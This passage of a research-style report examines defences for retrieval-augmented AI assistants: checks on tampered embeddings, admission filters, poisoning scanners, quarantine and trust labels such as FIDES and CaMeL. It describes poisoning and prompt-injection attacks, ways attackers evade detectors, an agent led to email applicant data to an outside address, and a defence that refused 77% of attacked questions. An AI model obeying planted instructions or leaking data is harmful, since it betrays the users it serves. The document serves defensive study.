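A sample of 50 takes about a minute and a half. If the attacker altered one embedding, the chance that the sample includes it is 50/950, or about 5%. If they altered ten, the chance of including at least one is

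1 − (900/950) × (899/949) × … × (891/941)

which is about 42%.

| Passages recomputed | Time on the Pi | Chance of including a single altered one | Chance of including at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 minutes | 5% | 42% |
| 245 | 7.4 minutes | 26% | 95% |
| 950 | 29 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The third column matters more against a careful attacker, who may need to alter only one embedding to change the answer to one question. Sampling is better at finding widespread tampering, or an honest mistake such as a publisher using the wrong model.

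A device that is idle at night could check a different 50 passages each time and get through the whole pack in 19 nights, though an altered embedding might affect answers in the meantime. Alternatively, it could recompute embeddings only for the passages it is about to put in a prompt. Doing this for three passages adds about five seconds to an answer that took roughly 25 seconds in one of the study's tests. The device would then check any passage an attacker had promoted, but never a buried one, because buried passages don't reach the prompt.

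Many organisations could avoid sampling by using a faster computer. An Apple M2 laptop embedded 5,000 documents with the same model, BGE-M3, in 966 seconds on its main processor. At that rate, 950 passages would take about three minutes. An organisation could recompute all the pack's embeddings once, replace the publisher's with its own and sign the result before loading it onto its devices.

### What has to match

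All these percentages assume that the device recognises any altered embedding it recomputes. An unaltered embedding can also differ from the recomputed one, so Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recording every setting that affects the numbers. Both sides need to use the same version of the embedding model, split text into tokens the same way and cut off long texts at the same point. Ten of the 950 passages were longer than 512 tokens, and their embeddings changed when the researchers cut the passages to that length.

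Numerical precision also affects embeddings. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. With 32-bit numbers, the largest difference between a desktop processor's embeddings and the Pi's was 0.04°. Some systems use 8-bit integers to save time, which changes embeddings by tens of degrees. With the 8-bit method in the study, an entry in an embedding could also change by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts the software processed in the same batch.

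Normalisation means scaling every embedding to length 1. If the publisher does this and the device doesn't, the numbers in their embeddings will differ even though the vectors point the same way. Some indexes rank by dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths. An attacker could then double an embedding's score by doubling its length, and a check that compares only angles would not detect the change.

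### How much difference a check can safely allow

If two uncompromised computers don't produce identical vectors from the same text, the device has to allow some difference. An attacker can then alter a vector by any amount smaller than the allowed difference.

In the warranty example, the old terms start 5° further from the question than the current ones. A check that allows 6° lets an attacker turn the old terms' embedding from 45° to 39°, just ahead of the current terms at 40°. A check that allows 4° stops them at 41°. In general, an attacker who alters one rival embedding can put it first when

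θ_rival − θ_right < α

where θ_right and θ_rival are the angles from the question to the right passage and its closest rival, and α is the largest difference the check allows. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the left side the margin, and the rule the margin law. An operator can calculate the exposure from honest embeddings and a list of typical questions, without attacking anything.

The researchers used BGE-M3 and a smaller model, MiniLM, to apply the rule to thousands of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the share of questions for which an attacker could put a rival first. The lower figures are for an attacker who knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's exact wording.

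| Difference allowed | BGE-M3, exact question known | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, exact question known | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 2.6° | 25% | 4.5% | 17% | 2.3% |
| 8.1° | 75% | 22% | 55% | 10% |
| 25.3° | 100% | 81% | 98% | 44% |

A difference of 2.6° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.999, which many engineers would probably consider a near-perfect match. The last row shows the threshold needed to accept 99.9% of honest embeddings when the device runs MiniLM with 8-bit numbers. Applying it to BGE-M3 is only an illustration, because the researchers didn't measure 8-bit noise for that model.

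The percentages overstate the danger somewhat. They leave out questions for which the right passage didn't rank first, which were 22% of the total for BGE-M3 and 30% for MiniLM. They also count each question separately, so one altered pack might not redirect them all. A close rival is sometimes harmless, as when it is a second copy of the same document, but in the warranty case it gives the wrong answer for a new pump.

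### What happened on the device

To test the effect on answers, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put 100 answerable questions to a 3-billion-parameter model on the Pi, with three passages retrieved for each. They added one editorial note saying that the requested information wasn't in the collection, and gave it an embedding as close to each question as the check allowed.

With no check on the embeddings, the note reached the prompt every time. With a limit of 2.6°, it reached the prompt for only 2% of questions, and the model answered 74% correctly, compared with 75% without an attack. With the 25.3° limit, the note reached the prompt for 94% of questions, correct answers fell to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%.

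The 2.6° limit stopped this attack even though, under the margin law, up to a quarter of questions are at risk. The note was off-topic, so its embedding had a long way to move, whereas the margin law concerns the closest rival. A fairly strict check may stop off-topic instructions and still allow someone to swap two similar passages.

The drop to 39% is also weaker evidence about harmless text than it appears, because the note contained an instruction to the model and the study assumes that reviewers approved it. Without that assumption, reviewers might have stopped the attack before the altered embeddings had any effect.

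### Compressed embeddings and the proposed remedy

Vector databases often compress embeddings to save memory. Product quantisation, for instance, cuts each embedding into short segments and replaces each segment with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. Even without any tampering, the restored embedding can point well away from the original, by up to 38° in a test on 57,638 documents with FAISS, a widely used search library.

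An audit that accepts errors of that size accepts almost any tampering. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered stored codes for 60 target questions, and all 60 alterations passed the audit. The attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the questions. Less compression left less room for tampering. According to the margin law, an audit of 8-bit storage left 2 to 15% of questions vulnerable across five collections, compared with 55 to 89% for 4-bit storage.

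Their remedy is to compare the compressed codes instead. The verifier computes the embedding from the text, compresses it with the same codebook and checks whether the codes match. Compression is coarse, so embeddings that differ only by tiny rounding errors usually get the same code. With product quantisation, at least 99.995% of honest embeddings matched exactly. When a value is so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding could change the result, the verifier accepts the neighbouring code but stores its own. The method accepted every honest embedding in the samples and caught all 60 altered ones.

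A verifier that has recomputed everything could overwrite the stored codes immediately, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis prefer to compare first. Silent replacement would repair the damage without anyone learning that a publisher or employee had tampered with the codes.

For packs that arrive uncompressed, they recommend that the device compute its own embeddings and discard the publisher's if it has the resources. The time this takes depends heavily on the embedding model. The Pi needed 29 minutes with BGE-M3, but MiniLM embedded the same collection, cut into 1,745 smaller pieces, in 73 seconds. MiniLM was less accurate, ranking the right passage first for 70% of questions, compared with 78% for BGE-M3. Checking eight embeddings a second while the assistant was answering slowed its output by 23 to 31%, so the work is better done when nobody is using the assistant.

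Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and develops commercial software in this area. They have released their code and data, so others can repeat the measurements.

### When a hosted service computes the embeddings

To recompute embeddings itself, a company needs a copy of the embedding model. A company that uses a hosted model, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, usually has no copy and can only ask the service to embed the text again. Comparing the new vectors with the stored ones can reveal that someone altered the company's database after the first request, but not a fault or dishonest change at the service, which could return the same wrong numbers twice. The company also can't control the service's hardware or batches, so it would have to allow for some difference between the stored and new vectors.

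Such a company can more practically check whether the stored embedding is still the one the service returned. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes a signed record for each embedding, called VectorPin. As soon as the embedding arrives, the company's software signs a hash of it together with a hash of the text and the name of the model. Because the embedding's hash must match exactly, the company can detect any later change to the numbers without running the model again, and an attacker has no tolerance to exploit.

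Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin can't help if the embedding was already false when the software signed it. The dishonest publisher in *Signed but Steerable* is such a case. Where a wrong answer would do serious harm, this is a good reason to choose an embedding model that the company can download and run itself.

Looking for embeddings with unusual statistics is a weaker option. Wanger tested two standard detectors on embeddings that an insider had altered to smuggle out data. Both failed against an attacker who had access to the detectors and changed each embedding by no more than about 8°. Steering retrieval is a different goal, so the result may not carry over, but by the margin law, changes of that size can reorder many answers.

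### When several customers share a database

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers shared databases in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It mainly warns that one group's embeddings may turn up in answers to another group and reveal private information. It recommends strict partitions between groups and permission checks in the database. Partitions also protect accuracy, because they keep one group's chunks out of another's rankings. However, the operator, or an intruder with the operator's access, may still be able to write to every partition.

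OWASP also recommends regular integrity audits and accepting data only from trusted, verified sources. A signed pack from a compromised publisher would meet the second condition, and the entry gives no method for auditing whether an embedding matches its text. The 2026 edition moves the category from eighth to ninth and leaves its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote by practitioners, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone tampers with embeddings.

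Vector databases offer customers little help with such an audit. Wanger checked the documentation of seven products and found no built-in check on the integrity or origin of stored embeddings, although operators can add their own. Outsiders can sometimes get write access as well. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) reported a flaw in ChromaDB, one of the seven, that let an outsider take over the server without logging in.

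By default, a VectorPin record doesn't include the customer or the place in the database it belongs to. If someone copies a chunk, along with its embedding and record, from one customer's collection into another's, the signature still checks out. VectorPin has optional fields for the customer, the collection and the individual entry, which prevent this if the signing software fills them in and the reading software compares them.

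## Checks before indexing: source lists, scanning, quarantine and sampled review

A signed record such as VectorPin can show that a chunk hasn't changed since it was indexed, but not whether it should have been indexed. The pipeline accepted the pump supplier's PDF because its format and size were acceptable. An admission step would add a decision about whether to trust a document before indexing it, and the published proposals differ in how that decision is made.

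| Control | What it decides | What it assumes | Which attacker it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources or files | Whether the source or file is on the list | Everyone who can write to a listed source is honest | An insider, or an intruder using a listed source's account |
| Author or domain rule | Whether the stated origin is acceptable | The origin is genuine and hasn't changed hands | Someone who forges a name or buys an expired domain |
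| Automated scan | Whether the text looks malicious | Malicious text looks different from honest text | Someone who writes an ordinary false statement |
| Quarantine | When the text becomes retrievable | Somebody or something will find the problem during the wait | Someone whose text passes the check |
| Human review of a sample | Whether the sampled documents are acceptable | Reviewers can recognise a false document | Someone who plants only a few |
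| Provenance records | Which stored chunks came from the same place | The records are complete | Someone nobody has noticed yet |

### Lists of approved files

In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a list of approved files and their hashes on a collection of official guidance on UK building regulations. The software, LightRAG, stores chunks and builds a knowledge graph, a map of the things a text mentions and how they relate. A filter kept chunks from unlisted files out of the prompt.

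With the filter, one attack produced the attacker's answer in 2.3% of attempts, down from 15.7% without it, and correct answers to the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%. Accuracy on other questions didn't fall, although a different filter setting lowered it by 32 percentage points.

Adding a second check, on the final answer, reduced the attack's success rate to zero. But that version refused to answer 77% of the attacked questions, and its accuracy on the others was only 32%. A success rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

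The filter compares hashes and doesn't assess content, so it should block a genuine new amendment as readily as a fake one. The thesis tested this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three of them correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was in the index but not on the list, and 16 when it was on the list.

Leaving the amendment off the list seemed harmless only because its wording still got past the filter. LightRAG had copied it into knowledge graph descriptions, which the filter didn't check. Planted text got through the same way. The thesis by He therefore recommends enforcing the list before indexing. That would close the gap, but the score would probably stay near three out of 20 until someone approved the amendment.

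Whoever approves amendments then becomes a target. In the thesis's test, all 18 answers repeated false values from three planted, fabricated amendment notices as current rules. An official-looking title shouldn't be enough to get a file onto the source list.

A publisher can also sign its documents, so that the pipeline can reject any without a valid signature. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, points out that this stops outsiders but not an insider with a valid signing key.

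Source lists work less well when many people can write to a source. Both routes for false answers in Ask Astro went through sources its developers had chosen. A rule about authors can be narrower than a list of sources, provided the site itself supplies the account name.

### What scanners look for

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five clues: phrases that tell a model to override its instructions, odd formatting such as too many capitals, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and embeddings far from the rest of the batch. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) has an "ingest guard" whose clues include how varied a document's vocabulary is and how often it repeats its most common word.

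A document that falsely claims a ten-year warranty would pass most of these checks. Only comparing it with another document that gave the correct term could expose the error.

Embeddings are little help in detecting false numbers. In Patil's test, changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 produced a passage whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.9998. RAGShield extracts each amount, identifies what it refers to and compares it with the figure given elsewhere for the same item. It caught all 430 altered amounts in passages from US tax publications, while a check based on embeddings missed 82% of them.

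The test suited the method, though, because Patil altered only amounts that appeared in at least two passages, which was true of 86 of the 199 kinds of amount in the collection. The false-alarm test also used 100 passages without any government figures, so the check had nothing to compare. A company's figures may also appear in two places without being independent, as in the finance director's memo and the intern's estimate.

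Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for groups of documents. Attackers often plant several similar texts for one question, so CleanBase links documents whose embeddings are unusually close and flags any group of three or more that are all linked to one another. It sets the threshold for a link at

μ + *z*σ

where μ is the average similarity between neighbouring documents, σ is the standard deviation, and *z* controls how strict the test is. Removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%.

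An attacker can respond by planting fewer documents or making them less alike. Jin and colleagues found that some attackers who did this largely escaped detection, but their attacks succeeded less often. The drop in success may be smaller with newer attacks. Confundo and DenialRAG each plant a single document, which can't form a group of three.

Jin and colleagues also found that wrongly removing honest documents did little harm, because other documents contained the same information. This is less likely to be true if a company has only one file on the Leeds office's costs.

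### Results against unfamiliar attacks

Detectors usually do best against the attack their designers had in mind. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks for repetition within a passage and for passages far from their nearest neighbours. It caught nearly all the planted texts of the kind it was tuned for, but few that had natural-sounding text added at the end. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items.

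In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) studied a filter that rejects documents matching too many of a set of sample questions. They got past it with ten documents that each matched only one target question. The documents filled all ten places in the prompt, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the planted answer for 88% of the targets.

A check for bursts of near-identical documents caught the simplest version of this attack. Pathak and Sharma then spread out the planted documents until their embeddings resembled those of a legitimate upload on a narrow subject. Their best classifier caught almost none of these documents.

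| Detector | Familiar or simple attack | Different or adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues | 125 of 128 caught | 4 of 64 caught |
| Patil | 430 of 430 caught | 69% caught |
| Pathak and Sharma | 100% caught by the burst check | 4.2% caught by the best classifier |

Patil's adapted attacks succeeded by writing amounts in forms the software didn't recognise, such as words instead of digits. Such forms may also be harder for a model to use, so the 31% that escaped wouldn't all have produced a false answer.

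Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, report removing over 90% of poisoned content by looking for words improbable in their context. The method depends on the attacker leaving such words in the text. Confundo's passages were easy for a language model to predict, so they might well escape detection.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, concludes that adaptive attackers "routinely" overturn a defence's apparent success. It rates about half of the studies in its poisoning and injection category as good for testing against such attackers. The earlier RAG security survey by Xu and colleagues says that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew about them. The two surveys cover different papers and may differ on what counts as a test.

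### Ten malicious documents among a million

Even a scanner with good results can produce more work than an organisation can handle. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 documents are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,009

documents, of which nine are malicious. Reading each for two minutes takes about 334 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. That person would find one malicious document for every 1,100 or so read, and staying alert would be hard.

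Catching all ten would hardly change the workload, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 1,009 documents and 34 hours. In Xu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the detector rejected 20% of clean items. At that rate, the workload would grow to about 203,000 documents and 6,800 hours.

Buyers therefore need to know the false-alarm rate at the setting they will use, but studies don't always report it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) looked for this figure in 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences. It found one for RAGuard, for example, but not for SeCon-RAG or PRA-RAG. It also checked whether researchers had tested their defences on planted texts without the copied question that PoisonedRAG puts at the start. A detector could do well just by recognising that copy.

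An organisation can reduce the work by scanning only selected documents. The table uses invented figures, including the number of malicious documents in each group. In this example, outsiders can write to sources holding 100,000 of the million documents, 20,000 documents arrived last month, and the assistant retrieved chunks from 20,000 documents in the same month.

| What is scanned | Malicious documents in it | Documents flagged | Malicious ones caught, on average | Reading time |
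|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 10,009 | 9 | 334 hours |
| Sources open to outsiders | 8 | 1,007 | 7.2 | 34 hours |
| Last month's arrivals | 2 | 202 | 1.8 | 7 hours |
| Documents retrieved last month | 6 | 205 | 5.4 | 7 hours |

Scanning by source saves a lot of time if most attackers are outsiders, but it misses Eve's false sales report. Scanning by recency spreads the work over time but doesn't reduce it much, because every document is new once and someone still has to read each one that is flagged. It also leaves older malicious documents in place.

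Scanning by retrieval is the most efficient in this example, since a document that no question retrieves can't affect an answer. But the check comes after the assistant has used the text. A document aimed at one rare question might be retrieved only once, and the check would come too late to prevent the damage. A company could instead check each document the first time a question retrieves it, before the assistant uses the text, though this would delay some answers.

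Random sampling is much better at finding common faults, such as outdated price lists or a parser that drops footers, than rare attacks. If ten documents in a collection of one million are malicious, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 259,000 documents, or some 8,600 hours of work at two minutes each. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained nothing bad, there could still be around 3,000 bad documents in the collection.

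All these calculations assume that a reviewer can recognise a malicious document in two minutes. Many people could spot a hidden instruction that quickly if they saw the extracted text, or a comparison like Prism's, rather than the original file. A false warranty term is harder to spot. Someone in purchasing might know that the supplier has never offered a ten-year warranty, but a security analyst probably wouldn't. Trail of Bits calls for people to keep reviewing Ask Astro's database, and those reviewers would likewise need to know Airflow.

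### Holding new documents back

Quarantine gives a check time to finish. Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared ways of handling new items when their automated checker had a backlog. In one, each item was available immediately but became unavailable if it hadn't passed within a second. They gave the checker the right answers in this test to isolate the effect of timing.

| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals | When clean items became available |
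|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | Immediately |
| Available only after passing | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Available while waiting | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Available while waiting, with a deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds, but then hidden for about 5 seconds |

The deadline limits how long unchecked text is available to

*T* + δ

where *T* is the time allowed and δ is the delay before the database stops returning the item. A separate program enforces the deadline, so a slow checker can't extend it.

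For most company assistants, waiting for the check seems better. Few employees would notice a six-second delay, especially if the connector collects files only once a day. The deadline makes more sense for live news or prices, where an old answer can also do harm. A check by a person might take a day, which would make waiting a much bigger drawback.

Quarantine doesn't correct a checker's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the perfect checker with their real detector's decisions, the detector wrongly approved 38 planted items in each run, and all 38 were still available at the end.

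### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

If a false document gets through, it may go unnoticed until a user complains. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that lets users report a wrong answer along with their question. The system then looks for the stored texts responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to identify the exact characters in a retrieved chunk that best explain the answer.

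The second method uses a log of what the model received. Without one, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct the prompt, because the attacker could have deleted the document or documents added later could have changed the ranking.

Both methods also work only if someone suspects the answer is wrong. The thesis by He suggests that the answer's tone gives users little warning. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers worded with strong confidence fell by only 4.3 points. An engineer might notice a wrong stair width, but a member of the public would probably accept it.

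Once an investigator has found one bad chunk, they can use provenance records to find others. Xu, Zhou and colleagues store each chunk's source, document version, ingestion batch and parent document, a fuller record than Ask Astro kept. In their test, removing everything from the affected source eliminated all the poison, but collateral removal of clean content was about 83%. It fell to 43% when they removed the affected batch and to zero when they removed individual items.

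Removing a single document is the best option only if the investigator knows that no others are affected. If an attacker has stolen a supplier's password, removing the one PDF that caused a complaint may leave other malicious files in place. It could be safer to hide everything uploaded from that account and restore the legitimate files later.

Removed items also have to stay removed after a backup is restored. Xu, Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each withdrawn item for as long as any backup contains it. Even with such a record, LightRAG's graph descriptions would be hard to clear, because they don't show which document they came from.

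### What the official guidance rests on

Other organisations offer guidance similar to OWASP's advice on verified sources and regular audits. *Data Provenance*, from the US research organisation RAND, suggests tracking data from ingestion onwards, scoring the trustworthiness of sources, and checking hashes, signatures and metadata. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is more general. It asks organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks but doesn't prescribe a way to admit documents to an index.

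All three are based mainly on judgement. RAND relies largely on material from companies such as IBM and Cleanlab and reports no experiments. Other work supports some of its advice. The thesis by He found that a list of hashes kept out most planted text, and Patil's analysis shows why a signature can't stop an insider.

Other parts look weaker in light of the experiments. RAND's signals for scoring trust include standard measures of retrieval quality, but those measure relevance, and attackers write planted text to be relevant. Citation counts and institutional affiliation are more plausible signals, but RAND gives no evidence that they detect poisoning, and a supplier's PDF would usually have no citations.

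In *Securing RAG*, Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) match risks to defences using a literature review that includes blog posts and industry reports. Their defences against corrupted knowledge include input validation, access limits and reranking. They acknowledge that validation is difficult because people can phrase malicious content in so many ways. Reranking has since done little to stop the Confundo attack.

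### Whether ingestion is the right place for the main control

A check at ingestion runs once per document and protects every later question without slowing any answer, which is one reason Jin and colleagues prefer to clean the database. In their survey, Xu and colleagues also call for more work on admission and provenance.

Pathak and Sharma argue that filtering at ingestion won't work against coordinated poisoning, because an attack and an honest upload can look the same when they arrive and differ visibly only when users start asking questions. Their detector for that later stage caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate cases. Måløy makes a broadly similar objection to filters in Copilot.

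But Pathak and Sharma's proof covers only decisions based on the documents and a set of sample questions. They accept that the limit doesn't apply to checks on who supplied a document, though many open sources have no reliable way to establish identity. The strongest result for admission control in a full system, from He, used a list of approved files and did not try to recognise malicious text. The evidence against relying on scanners is therefore much stronger than the evidence against controlling who may write to the index.

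For a small collection with known authors, such as building regulations or a company's own warranty terms, an approved list should probably be the main control. A support queue can't rely on one because it exists to accept text from customers nobody has vetted. Scanning may still catch careless attacks there, but the company should assume that some malicious text will reach the model and should limit what that text can do.

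## Source labels that stay with the text after indexing: FIDES, CaMeL and RobustRAG

Software can stop an assistant from acting on a malicious email even after the email has reached the index. To do that, it has to identify the text that came from outsiders and track where that text goes.

An integrity label records how much a company trusts the source of a piece of text. The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Anything derived from several chunks takes the lowest level among them, so a summary of nine trusted chunks and one untrusted chunk is untrusted. *SPA* (2026) traces the idea to Biba's work in computer security, under which low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs.

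Suppose someone in accounts asks when the pump supplier's invoice is due and where to send the money. The assistant retrieves the company's approved payments policy, which allows 30 days, and an email from outside the company saying the supplier has a new bank account.

| Text | Label | May the assistant show it? | May the assistant send a payment based on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments policy | Trusted | Yes | Yes |
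| Email about the new account | Untrusted | Yes | No |
| Answer that combines them | Untrusted | Yes | No |

The employee can read the answer and call the supplier to check, but the assistant can't send the payment by itself. The rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem with the email, so it would also hold up a payment to a genuine new account.

A label can also list everyone who might have written the text. In the notation of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, if A, B and C can write to one document and B, C and D to another, the label on a text that combines them is

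{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

This effectively determines the content boundary for a single answer. Confidentiality labels combine the opposite way, so only B and C, who may read both documents, may read the result.

Showing an answer can leak data. EchoLeak, the LLM scope violation in Copilot, did so through an image in the answer. By default, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only the assistant's tool calls, such as sending an email, though their design allows earlier checks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would apply the confidentiality rule to an image like EchoLeak's.

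### How FIDES keeps the label from spreading

Once the model in a simple agent (an assistant that can use tools) reads one untrusted email, these rules treat everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted and block every important action for the rest of the task.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which chooses the actions. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. If a user asks it to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the main model can pass the variable holding them to a second model that has no tools. The second model writes the summary, FIDES stores it in another untrusted variable, and the main model sends it without reading it. An instruction in one of the emails could spoil the summary but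 couldn't change the recipient. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023.

Some tasks depend on what the text says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and a company may decide that one such answer from an untrusted source is safe enough to act on. The main model can also open the variable and read the email, but the rules then restrict what it can do.

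### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent using GPT-4o. With the checks on, they counted no successful attacks against either the simple agent or FIDES, but the two differed in how much useful work they could still do without an attack.

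| Setting | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives an 8% advantage for FIDES, which is the gap between the last two columns. FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. The simple agent did well on travel because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after it had read untrusted text. GPT-4o often handled FIDES's variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, so the drop in completed tasks may be smaller with current models.

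Many failures were intentional. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

The result of zero successful attacks also depended on good labels. The researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

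In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to label-based systems. Companies already ask people to approve important actions, so an agent that needs fewer approvals has a benefit that task completion doesn't measure. On AgentDojo, even a basic label check reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, gives the model the labels and rules so that the model can take them into account when planning. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

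PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement covers everything the parser extracted, including any small white text the user couldn't see. The study assumed that people would approve the requests and ran its tests without attacks, so it doesn't show how well people judge what they endorse.

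### CaMeL: choosing the steps before reading the text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the steps of a task before any outside text arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. One sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The other, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls for it. That text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

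If an employee asks CaMeL to pay the supplier's latest invoice, a malicious email can't make it forward the mailbox as well. But the program may include a step that looks up the supplier's account number. If the email supplies a false one, CaMeL would pay the attacker while following the steps the employee wanted.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and who may read it, then checking those records before each use of a tool. A company could require the account number to come from its approved supplier list, but someone has to write that policy. Without such policies, CaMeL doesn't check data flow at all, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

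The fixed program also limits CaMeL. Kolluri and colleagues note that its plan can't depend on what the tools return, so it can't read a to-do list and then work out how to complete each item. FIDES can read the list, but its later actions are then restricted.

Reports differ on how much these defenses reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Kolluri and colleagues, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers together, put the loss in task completion at up to 30%. Since that figure is a maximum for both systems, CaMeL's typical loss could be much smaller.

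Labels can also be lost when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data out. Ask Astro had a similar flaw, because it pasted GitHub's account names into the same text as the comments.

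Multi-CaMeL addresses this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data separately. Across a wider set of attacks, the success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that standard attacks seldom exploit the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

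### Who labels the mailbox

Costa and colleagues assume that data already has labels or that software can infer them. In an ingestion pipeline, the best time to assign a label is when the connector collects a document, because later steps may keep only the text. Each chunk and any summary made from it then have to inherit the label. The provenance records used to trace bad chunks contain much of the information needed for labeling.

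Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers set the labels for each data source. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned that FIDES would treat unlabelled sources as trusted, but according to Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled tool results count as untrusted unless the developer changes the setting. Developers should check which rule their version follows, because under the first, FIDES would treat an attacker's text as trusted if they forgot to label its source.

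Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to the software that connects agents to GitHub. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled untrusted, and those from private repositories trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but it judges text by who can read the repository rather than by who wrote it. If an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private repository, the customer's words become trusted. The same would happen to the pump supplier's PDF if a company trusted everything in its internal folders.

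A single label for a whole mailbox causes problems whether the label is trusted or untrusted. If it is trusted, the assistant can make a payment based on the email about the new bank account, so the label offers no protection. If it is untrusted, the assistant has to ask for approval even when a payment instruction really comes from the finance director. People who get these requests often may start approving them without reading.

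The lowest-label rule makes this worse as the assistant reads more. If a share *u* of chunks is untrusted and the assistant retrieves *k* of them, the chance that the answer will be untrusted is

1 − (1 − *u*)^*k*

assuming that each retrieved chunk is equally likely to be untrusted, independently of the others. The shares below are invented.

| Untrusted share of chunks | Answer from 5 chunks | Answer from 20 chunks |
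|---|---|---|
| 10%, with outsiders' emails labelled separately | 41% | 88% |
| 50%, with the whole mailbox untrusted | 97% | Almost 100% |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Hiding untrusted text in variables delays this, but retrieving more passages, which weakened the PoisonedRAG attack, makes it happen sooner.

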